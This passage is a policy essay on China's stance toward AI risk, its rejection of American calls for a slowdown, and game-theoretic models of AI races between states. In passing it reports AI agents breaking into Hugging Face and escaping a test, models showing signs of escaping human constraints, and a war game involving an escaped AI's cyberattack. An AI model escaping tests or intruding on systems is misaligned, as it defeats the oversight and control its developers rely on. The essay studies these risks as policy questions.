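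The targets for adoption are much more specific than the goal of making AI "safe, reliable and controllable," so it is easier to tell when officials have missed them. According to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy*, Gong Ke, a senior Chinese AI policy researcher, described an action plan that aims for AI agents to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

### Xi's speeches in July and September 2026

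Arcesati believes Xi's July speech in Shanghai contains his first known mention of losing control of AI in particular. At a Politburo session in January, he had raised the danger of losing control of future technologies in general. In the July speech, he also distinguished risks inherent in AI from those that arise as people use it. Arcesati thinks this distinction may reflect concern about flaws in the models themselves, but she doubts that it shows concern about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intended.

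Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, noticed that Xi gave safety a prominent place in the speech, as he had at a national science conference a few days earlier. Chinese leaders used to leave it until the end or mention it in passing. She thinks this changed because officials treated the safety of frontier models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and take it more seriously now that those models are close to the frontier. She also thinks that China wants to look like a credible leader abroad, and that it is not yet clear whether action will follow.

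Xi's speech still put development first. *Who Will Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong, 2026) lists its four points, which begin with openness and innovation before turning to risk. *Hong Kong can serve as a 'launch pad' for AI firms* (Li, 2026) reports Xi's hope that AI would drive shared prosperity in all countries. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, noted that Xi also recommitted China to open-source AI, though she expected more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may release.

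Lu's explanation fits a pattern that Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described in 2025. They argued that Beijing tightens its control of AI when it feels confident about its technology and economy, and loosens it when it feels weak or behind. If they are right, China is likely to become more cautious as it catches up, and a proposal that would keep it behind is badly timed. The pattern is plausible, but Singer and Sheehan based it on only a few shifts in policy.

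At the White House in September, Xi said both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control." The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasted his apparent openness to setting boundaries with Trump's opposition to guardrails. Xi also proposed that the two countries "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI," according to the Chinese foreign ministry's record of the meeting, as reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026).

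Hours earlier Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. The passages Stan quotes from the Chinese record do not support Trump's claim about China, but they do not propose limiting development either. Xi also gave up little with his words, because they made him look like the more responsible leader and did not commit any Chinese company to anything.

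### Warnings in the party press

Articles in the party press are aimed mainly at officials and other party members, so they are less likely than a speech in Washington to be meant as diplomacy. Two 2026 pieces on the website of *Qiushi*, the party's leading journal of theory, show why it matters how much a speaker stands to lose by making a statement.

Zhong's article appeared in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Zhong treats loss of control as a real risk and cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that people will lose control of AI completely. But Zhong opposes any refusal to develop AI. Zhong also blames the break-in on America's market-led policy, though it is convenient for a Chinese writer to argue that America is careless.

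In mid-November *Qiushi* published an article signed Qing Yuan, and later that month the journal's website ran a companion piece containing the second warning. *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints (Qiushi, 2026). It added that during an "intelligence explosion," in which AI rapidly becomes more capable, AI could develop goals that people never intended and might threaten human survival. The passage does not blame the United States, and the danger it describes would apply equally to a Chinese model.

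*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understood the key term more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The article did not call for slowing down. The companion piece also criticizes the fact that a few rich countries own 87% of large models while most developing countries are left out, which is a reason to build more AI.

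Views on AI also vary within the party press. In June, *Hongqi Wengao*, a sister journal of *Qiushi*, published an essay by Yang Jianlei, who described AI as a tool for production with no independent consciousness or values. He thought panic about machines replacing people came from misunderstanding the technology and could lead to strategic errors. He saw China's main problems as its dependence on foreign chips and its habit of following other countries' inventions.

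Security officials also worry about American AI. On September 13 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing is less afraid of rogue AI than of people using AI to tear society apart. Fear of American models could just as easily lead China to build stronger models of its own as to negotiate.

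### An association, not a regulator

The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. The universities and research institutes that set it up with government support include Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the state-linked institute that tests models. The association made its international debut around the Paris summit in February 2025. The association's Chinese name describes it as a research network and puts development before safety, an order reversed in the English name, presumably for foreign readers.

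Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest studied the association in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Carnegie, 2025). They found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions of AI safety and that it also advised the government. Scientists and policy experts who were worried about frontier AI had pushed for its creation, and the state let them speak abroad on China's behalf.

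The association can bring experts together, publish research and give foreign scientists a contact in China. Unlike the internet regulator, it can't keep a chatbot off the market or punish a company. Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body with its own budget and staff to test models, though it isn't a regulator either. In China, the association's members do most of the testing in their own laboratories.

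By the fourth test, Chinese concern about frontier AI has produced an institution, but a fairly weak one. The growth in research is clearer. The 2025 edition of Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* found that Chinese researchers' output of frontier AI safety papers had more than doubled in a year. Researchers are unlikely to have spent so much time on the subject just to impress foreigners, but their papers don't oblige companies to do anything.

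### Scientists who warn of losing control

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. *The Economist* reported in 2024 that he considered AI a greater threat to people than nuclear or biological weapons. Xi had written to him that June to praise his work. The letter shows that a scientist can voice such fears and stay in favour, though it doesn't mean that Xi shares them.

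Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu who now runs an AI research institute at Tsinghua, signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, also signed it. At a forum in Beijing in July 2026, Zeng said that the risk of AI replacing people and driving them extinct had always existed, and that people must not forget their responsibility to control AI, according to Guancha's *The Risk That AI Will Replace Humans and Cause Their Extinction* (2026).

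Six months earlier *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, had published *Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a dialogue with Zeng about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The party could have kept him out of its newspaper, so it evidently considers the subject fit for discussion.

A few prominent Chinese experts have gone beyond warnings and endorsed a conditional slowdown. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, called on governments to be ready to license the development of very powerful models and to halt it if the models showed worrying capabilities. Its co-authors included Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the government on AI. But the three were writing in an international journal alongside Western scientists, and no Chinese rule has adopted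 the idea.

### Companies and experts who put development first

Foreign experts used to say that China was not "AGI-pilled," meaning that it did not take seriously the prospect of AGI, an AI as capable as people at most mental tasks. Gong's account of the adoption targets supports that view, since he described a plan to spread AI rather than build AGI. But the view no longer describes Chinese companies well. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) cites Alibaba, which publicly embraced AGI and superintelligence as goals.

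Chinese developers also want AI to build its successors. According to jacquesthibs, Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training," and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement a very plain idea. Jacquesthibs thinks many Chinese companies believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, which would explain why they see less danger in continuing.

In September 2026, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, suggested that American labs might perceive risks that Chinese labs could not, because the American labs had far more computing power (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). He argued that Chinese developers should therefore go faster until they could perceive those risks too. He also wanted to balance development against risk.

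Huawei sells AI chips to the companies Xu wants to speed up, so he had a commercial reason to say this. But his premise may well be right. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab agrees that people in American labs may see more dangerous behaviour because their work is closer to the frontier. If so, evidence from American labs could do more to change Chinese minds than further appeals to caution. Xu's remedy is much less sensible, because it would bring more companies to the frontier before anyone knows how to control the dangerous behaviour.

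### How China answered the call to slow down

The Chinese press had reported the American warnings without much hostility. On September 10, two days before Amodei's essay, a state newspaper's website ran a *Global Times* report on three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) includes a translation.

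The tone changed after Amodei combined the warnings with a request for tighter chip controls. On September 14, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hinder good global governance. *Pacing The Frontier* (Collins, 2026) reports that Beijing also dismissed the calls as coming from a "Cold War playbook." Guo did not deny that AI is dangerous, and he neither offered nor explicitly ruled out a slowdown on other terms.

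*Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper owned by *People's Daily*, argued against the proposal at length two days later. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts argued that Amodei and his opponents in the US government both wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, thought AI companies were looking for a face-saving excuse because their huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

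The argument has some force, since Amodei's plan was meant to preserve America's lead. But the experts Qi quotes work on telecoms and trade, and they don't address whether the danger is real. Evidence against Ma's prediction also emerged two months later. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to fix security problems, and that Altman said OpenAI had slowed its internal work at "a real competitive cost."

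Even *Global Times* treated the risks as real. Its article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) argued that declaring a winner would not remove shared AI risks, and it quoted Chinese experts who urged cooperation. Beijing therefore probably objects more to American terms than to the idea that AI is dangerous. Objecting to the terms could also be a convenient way to refuse a slowdown that Beijing wouldn't want on any terms. None of the Chinese experts in these articles endorsed Amodei's plan.

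### The Hong Kong forum

The clearest public rejection by Chinese experts came on December 2, 2026, at a forum on AI governance at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The *South China Morning Post* reported it the next day, and Faisal's article draws on that report. The speakers were responding to essays that Amodei and Altman had published on November 30. Both essays warned about the pace of development. Amodei had also proposed legally requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new capabilities.

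Gao Wen, who runs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research centre in Shenzhen, said that "development is paramount" and that he did not want restrictions that hinder it "simply because of one concern or another." Gao sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, and he lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. He is probably closer to the government's thinking than most professors, though he doesn't speak for it, and he said nothing that would cause him trouble at home. His laboratory also develops AI, so he has a stake in whether it is restricted.

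Gao did make an exception for systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives without human involvement, which he would restrict. Taken literally, that could cover many systems, including AI that builds its own successors and perhaps the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July. Those are the systems Amodei most wants to slow down. The two men may therefore disagree less about which systems are dangerous than about whether such systems are close enough to justify limits now.

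Gong Ke objected to letting a few company chiefs decide how fast AI develops. He wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, with strict safety requirements like those in civil aviation. Amodei had also proposed civil aviation as a model in June. But an aircraft can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified it, so a similar rule could delay an AI system considerably, regardless of market demand.

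Xue Lan, who moderated the discussion, was more cautious. He warned that leading companies might not know in advance when a model would break through the limits they had set for it. This weakens Gao's exception, because a government can't restrict only the systems that escape their limits if nobody can identify them beforehand. Xue did not call for a slowdown at the forum, although he had endorsed the idea of a conditional halt two years earlier. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) also describes experts who wanted innovation to continue alongside safety measures and global cooperation.

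### Concern, rules and pace

Chinese concern about AI risk is real and has grown. The best evidence is what the party tells its own members, especially in the Third Plenum decision and the November warning in *Qiushi*, along with the growth in safety research. Xi's statements to foreign audiences add little evidence. Leaders seem more certain about the dangers of misuse, foreign cyberattacks and social unrest than about the danger of losing control of AI, but since July 2026 it has been hard to argue that they have never considered that danger.

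Support for rules is stronger still. Xi has asked for new laws, the five-year plan will bring more regulation, and even Gao and Gong want some safety requirements. People in China who put development first favour regulation more than many of their American counterparts do. But they mostly want to regulate how people use AI and whether it can be trusted, and the leadership has not yet turned its warnings about loss of control into firm duties for frontier developers.

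There is very little sign that China is willing to slow down. No Chinese leader has proposed a slowdown, the government attacked the American proposal, and Chinese companies are openly pursuing AI that improves itself. This is good evidence that China would not slow down if the United States did so alone, but not that it would refuse on any terms, because the American proposal came with chip controls and a promise to preserve America's lead. A better test would be an offer that restrained both countries equally, or one limited to the self-modifying systems that Gao would restrict.

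## When competition makes safety rules self-defeating

China would probably not slow down if the United States did so alone. Whether that makes an American safety rule a mistake depends on how much a country gains by racing, how much danger the racing adds and how bad a catastrophe would be. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show for which combinations of these values the China objection holds, though it can't supply the values themselves.

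### Four games

In a simple model, two countries each choose once between restraint and racing. If only one races, it gains an advantage worth A and the other loses the same amount. If both race, neither gains an advantage. If a catastrophe occurs, each country loses L, whoever caused it. The probability of a catastrophe is r if one country races, R if both do, and zero if neither does.

If its rival is careful, a country gets 0 by holding back and A − rL by racing, so racing is the better choice when A is greater than rL. If its rival races, the country gets −A − rL by holding back and −RL by racing, so racing is the better choice when A is greater than (R − r)L.

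Let A be 10 and L be 100. These numbers and the probabilities below are illustrative, not estimates.

| r | R | Payoff from racing alone | Payoff from holding back alone | Payoff if both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 5 | −15 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | 20% | −5 | −25 | −20 | Stag hunt |
| 5% | 30% | 5 | −15 | −30 | Chicken |
| 15% | 30% | −5 | −25 | −30 | Restraint always best |

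In the prisoner's dilemma, racing raises a country's payoff by 5 whatever the other does. Both countries therefore race and get −10 each, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither raced. The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* attributes this structure to the popular argument that we should carry on because someone worse will build the technology if we don't.

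In the stag hunt, a country should race only if it expects the other to race. With these payoffs, it should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back too. The China objection is then correct about a country that holds back alone, but a credible agreement would remove the reason to race.

Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If China is certain to race, the United States loses 15 by holding back and 30 by racing, so it should hold back even though China never complies. But each country gains by convincing the other that it will race no matter what, and both may succeed.

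In the last case a country should restrain itself whatever its rival does. The only difference from the stag hunt is that the second racer adds 15 percentage points of risk instead of 5. Much therefore depends on whether a second racer adds a lot of risk, for example because the two cut corners in response to each other, or whether one careless developer is already enough to cause the catastrophe.

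In all four games, holding back alone makes a catastrophe less likely. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, it halves the risk, from 10% to 5%. The careful country ends up in a weaker position, but its safety rule would be self-defeating only if a rival racing alone were more dangerous than both countries racing together. This is possible if the careful country would otherwise have won with a safer AI, but showing it requires a model in which countries can be more or less careful.

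### The prize and the danger

Small changes in A can produce a different game. If A falls from 10 to 4, the prisoner's dilemma in the first row becomes a game in which restraint is always best. If A rises to 20, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. As a rule of thumb, racing against a careful rival is a mistake when r exceeds A/L.

People disagree widely about how much a country would gain by building AGI first. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn the technology into wealth, military power or influence, which might be too expensive or unworkable. It also advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. If theft works, the winner's advantage won't last long.

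The belief that winning the race would bring a large prize usually rests on the idea that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear rival, perhaps by finding its submarines or building a perfect missile defence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. They also point out that a groundless fear of being disarmed could still make a government quick to attack in a crisis. The belief in a large prize is therefore dangerous even if it is mistaken.

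Some people would put A as high as L, because they consider defeat by an authoritarian rival as bad as a catastrophe. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma unless catastrophe is certain, so they can make the China objection without any figures on AI risk, and no such figures will change their minds. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning about this attitude from *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind.

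*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that expects to become helpless has a strong reason to attack first. Racing also makes loss of control more likely and threatens liberal democracy, since whoever controls such an AI could use it at home. The paper concludes that two governments that put survival first face a trust dilemma, essentially the stag hunt, and should cooperate.

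Katzke and Futerman show that the value of a decisive advantage (A) and the risk of catastrophe (r) tend to rise together, which advocates of racing often overlook. But r has to rise fast enough to outweigh the gain in A. If a decisive advantage were worth 50 and a catastrophe cost 100, a lone racer would have to face more than a 50% chance of catastrophe before restraint became its best answer to a careful rival. The threshold depends heavily on Katzke and Futerman's assumption that governments put survival first, because a government that does so would rate extinction or nuclear war as far worse than coming second. If the cost of catastrophe (L) is 1,000 and A is still 50, any risk above 5% is enough to make restraint the better choice.

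### Three formal models

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, an American research organisation, models two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace. The model assumes that one of them will reach AGI first. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. The expected gain from accelerating is then 20% of the difference between 100 and 40, or 12. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the expected harm from the added danger is below 12. If it is above 12, both can hold back, and neither has a reason to accelerate alone.

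In all versions of their model, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. But the model assumes that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do (R equals r in the notation above). A country facing a racer then can't reduce the danger by holding back, so chicken can't arise for the reason it does in the table. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that others could change. Their conclusion about facing a racing rival follows from this assumption and is not a finding about AI.

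They also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, with some income from ordinary AI in the meantime. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. The threat works best when AGI seems distant, because cheating would then cost a country years of income from steady progress. When AGI seems close, a country that cheats has little to lose from later punishment. If Amodei is right that AI research has sped up drastically, restraint has become harder to sustain just as the danger has grown. The threat is also useless if nobody can detect cheating.

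*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, presents a model in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeating the game makes their competition worse, but adding shared risks that build up over time can create conditions for cooperation. Shared danger favors cooperation in both models, but repetition helps in only one, so a policymaker shouldn't rely on repetition alone to produce restraint.

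*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one country can be ahead. A country that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophic loss of control if it wins. A country that pauses takes no risk and is slower, but may still win. In the harshest setting they plot, the winner takes everything and small differences in ability matter a lot. If the countries are level in that setting, the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable once the catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Pausing alone becomes the best choice once it is about 8.9 times as bad.

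This changes when one competitor has a lead. With a gap of 0.2 on Roussel and colleagues' scale, the leader should pause even against a racing rival once the catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good, while the laggard should keep racing until it is about 3.6 times as bad. They call the range between those thresholds "Subversion". It looks like what people who make the China objection fear, with a responsible leader and a laggard trying to overtake it. Yet pausing is in the leader's own interest, and the leader still has a 62% chance of winning because its lead is large.

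The paper's weakest part is its claim that governments increasingly see the danger. The evidence is mainly expert statements, polls, and summits and institutes from 2023 to 2025. Two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group. The model depends on what decision-makers believe, and although public concern has grown, Trump dismissed the warnings in September 2026.

Cooperation in a stag hunt fails if even one government doesn't believe in the danger. Suppose Beijing accepts the figures in the table's second row while Washington accepts those in the first. Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing, knowing this, will race too, although it would have preferred to hold back. The same happens if the two governments' beliefs are reversed. Evidence that persuades a rival of the danger can therefore be more valuable than a promise of good behaviour, and a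 government that is already worried has a reason to share it.

War games give a rough idea of how officials might reason. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the "Two Moonshots" exercise, in which participants played American officials who learned that China was spending $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then said it had reached AGI and asked for government support. Over six runs, participants who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or hinder China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

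That matches the models, since the two groups disagreed about A and r and chose accordingly. But the players represented only the American side, in a short exercise with nothing at stake, so the game can't show how China would respond.

### How careful a leader can afford to be

Countries usually fall somewhere between reckless and fully restrained. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) therefore models safety as a matter of degree. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

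A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. It gets 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind which team wins safely, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad to it as a disaster.

In a race between two teams, both know that the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the rival's expected payoff is s(1 − e). To win instead, the rival must make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, which means choosing a safety level below s − d. Its best winning choice is just below that limit, with an expected payoff of about s − d. The rival therefore gains by undercutting only if s − d is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s greater than d/e.

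The leader chooses the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the rival to undercut it. That level is d/e, the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses 0.2 if enmity is 1, 0.4 if enmity is 0.5, and complete safety if enmity is 0.2. The leader is therefore more careful when its lead is longer or its rival is less hostile.

We can read the gap as the lead divided by the time complete precautions would take. A three-month lead is a gap of 0.2 if complete precautions take 15 months. If safety researchers found methods that halved that time, the same lead would be a gap of 0.4 and the leader could be twice as careful, even if its rival had the methods too. This is a good argument for sharing safety techniques with competitors, as long as they don't also make the competitors' AI much more capable.

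### A minimum standard for one side or both

The following cases extend Armstrong and colleagues' model to regulation, which they did not study. The cases assume a gap of 0.2, an enmity of 1, and a rule that sets a minimum safety level.

| Rule | Who wins | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.2 | 80% |
| Minimum of 0.3, leader only | Rival | About 0.1 | About 90% |
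| Minimum of 0.6, leader only | Rival | About 0.4 | About 60% |
| Minimum of 0.6, both | Leader | About 0.8 | About 20% |

Without a rule, the leader can't raise its safety level above 0.2 without losing to a rival that takes no precautions. A rule that holds the leader to at least 0.3 lets the rival win with any safety level below 0.1. At an enmity of 1, the rival gets nothing from losing, so it chooses a level just under 0.1. The leader then loses and the world is less safe, which is the strict form of the China objection.

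If only the leader has to meet a minimum safety level of 0.6, the rival can win with a safety level of almost 0.4. The leader still loses, but a disaster is less likely than with no rule, because the rival now has time to be careful. With these numbers, a rule that binds only the leader is self-defeating if its minimum is between 0.2 and 0.4. Below 0.2, it requires only what the leader would do anyway, and above 0.4, it makes the world safer but the leader loses its lead.

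The improvement above 0.4 depends heavily on the rival using its extra time for safety. A rival that thought the dangers were imaginary would take no precautions, and a disaster would be certain. The people most worried about losing to China would probably doubt that Beijing would spend the time on safety. They could be right, though Chinese officials do worry about uncontrolled AI.

If the minimum of 0.6 applies to both, the rival can't drop below it, so the leader can go up to almost 0.8 and still win. The rule therefore makes the leader much more careful and raises its expected payoff from 0.2 to about 0.8.

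However, at an enmity of 1 the rival gains nothing from this deal, because it gets 0 whenever the leader wins. It would much rather the leader were regulated alone. At an enmity of 0.5, its payoff doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 as the leader becomes safer, so it has a reason to accept. A common rule therefore appeals to a trailing rival only if it prefers the leader winning safely to a disaster, or if the leader offers it something else.

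*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal can hold without an outside enforcer because each side would lose by breaking it. When the prize for coming first is large, though, the deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too wide nor too narrow. Trump's refusal to share AI with China when America is leading rules out this kind of deal.

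Rivals are also tempted to cheat under the common rule. If the leader's safety level is 0.8, a rival that secretly drops slightly below 0.6 wins the race. The leader can protect itself by choosing a less ambitious level, such as 0.7. It then loses only to a rival that drops below 0.5, which should be easier to notice. A lead therefore lets the leader keep a promise without losing the race to a small violation.

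In the model, rules within one country can also help even if China never joins. The leader's safety level depends on its closest competitor, which for an American lab may well be another American lab. Suppose the leading lab is 0.02 ahead of an American rival and 0.2 ahead of a Chinese one, and enmity between all the labs is 1. Without a rule, competition limits the leader's safety level to 0.02. A rule that binds both American labs can raise that to almost 0.2 before the Chinese lab can win. The American labs could then use most of the national lead for safety instead of using it up competing with each other.

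These results come from a very simple model, which assumes that there is one race with one winner and that a careless loser does no harm. It also assumes that the gap never changes, although a rival with fewer new American models to copy might slow down too. In the model, precautions always slow development, but in practice some of them make a product more reliable and easier to sell. No real rule can set safety at 0.6. Congress can't use the model to decide how strict to be, but the model does show that a rule's effect depends on the lead, the rival's attitude and whom the rule binds.

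### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that a race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is right behind it has to skimp on safety to stay ahead. They drew each team's capability at random and compared what happens when no team knows any capability, including its own, with what happens when every team knows them all. If capability varies by as much as complete safety would set a team back, and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster with two teams is 50% in the first case and 67% in the second.

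More teams usually make this worse. With five, the figures rise to 80% and 83%, because the gap between the top two is smaller on average. But more teams can reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Weak teams take the most risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. It is always safest for teams to know no one's capability, including their own, but when enmity is low, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only their own.

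Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) reach a less gloomy result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close have more reason to cut corners on safety. They also find that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes a large difference to the chance of winning.

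*Racing to the Precipice* recommends keeping rivals ignorant of each other's progress, but nobody can restore that ignorance now that anyone can test a released model and estimate the lead. Secrecy about unreleased models still matters, because inspections under an agreement could reveal that the two countries are closer than they had thought, which might tempt one of them to rush ahead. Neither paper's result is a reason to withhold warnings about accidents, since a country can warn its rival of a danger without revealing who is ahead.

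According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy risky technologies, a state that is behind in a race and is either not very capable or only moderately hostile does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. This suggests that countries behind in a race are not always reckless, but it is less reassuring about China, whose best models are only months behind.

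### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a way to stop a race without relying on trust. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states don't try to dominate through AI because they expect rivals to sabotage any such project, perhaps with covert cyberattacks at first and, in the extreme, by bombing data centres.

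In the first row of the table, a lone racer gains 5 on balance. To deter it, a threat of sabotage must cancel that gain. Stopping the project isn't enough, because the racer would then be no worse off than if it had never tried, so the attack must also do damage. If sabotage succeeds half the time, it must inflict a loss of more than 5. If it succeeds only a fifth of the time, the loss must be more than 20, twice the original prize, and an attack that destructive starts to look like an act of war.

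*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat of attack isn't credible. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, or count on intelligence good enough to justify starting a war. There is also no obvious point in AI progress at which to strike. A country that thought it could finish before the attack came would have a reason to hurry, so the doctrine could speed up the race it is supposed to prevent.

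Rendall and colleagues are doubtful too. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They think an attack could become more plausible if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, and they compare the risk Washington might then accept with the one it took in the Cuban missile crisis. That possibility is also a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and negotiate afterwards, which assumes that China would let the United States win without a fight.

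In a second RAND war game, described in another *Infinite Potential* report, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times. Players faced a huge cyberattack without knowing who was behind it, and they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Under a doctrine of mutual sabotage, a government could easily mistake an escaped AI's attack for the rival's first strike and retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

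The critics make a strong case against MAIM as a policy, especially on its lack of a clear threshold. Their case against it as a prediction is weaker, because governments may sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not they adopt a doctrine. Quiet cyberattacks cost much less than bombing and are easier to deny. They might delay a project without deterring anyone, and they would damage the trust that cooperation in a stag hunt requires.

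Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest spending less effort on winning or restricting the race and more on surviving it, through more resilient systems and better defences against AI-enabled weapons. In the simple game, this would reduce both the damage from a catastrophe and the advantage of coming first. The smaller advantage would make restraint easier, but the reduced damage would make racing more attractive. Still, a country can build these defences without waiting for China to agree.

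In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could increase strategic stability. A faster race would shorten the period of uncertainty about who is ahead. But it would also leave less time to make the systems safe, which is the main source of danger in the models above.

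### Whether talk of a race creates one

The models so far take the players' beliefs and goals as given. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks Americans are helping to create the race they describe. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." They add that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story becomes widely accepted.

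Talk of racing rivals is common. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called for actions that speed up American innovation and slow down rivals. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups that had privileged information and stood to gain from confrontation exaggerated foreign threats.

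Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is more convincing about Beijing than about Chinese companies. CNAS finds that AGI is rising on the Chinese government's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim of China's AI community the way it is in Silicon Valley. However, Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Chinese companies have commercial reasons to build very powerful AI, and they would probably try even if no American politician had mentioned a race.

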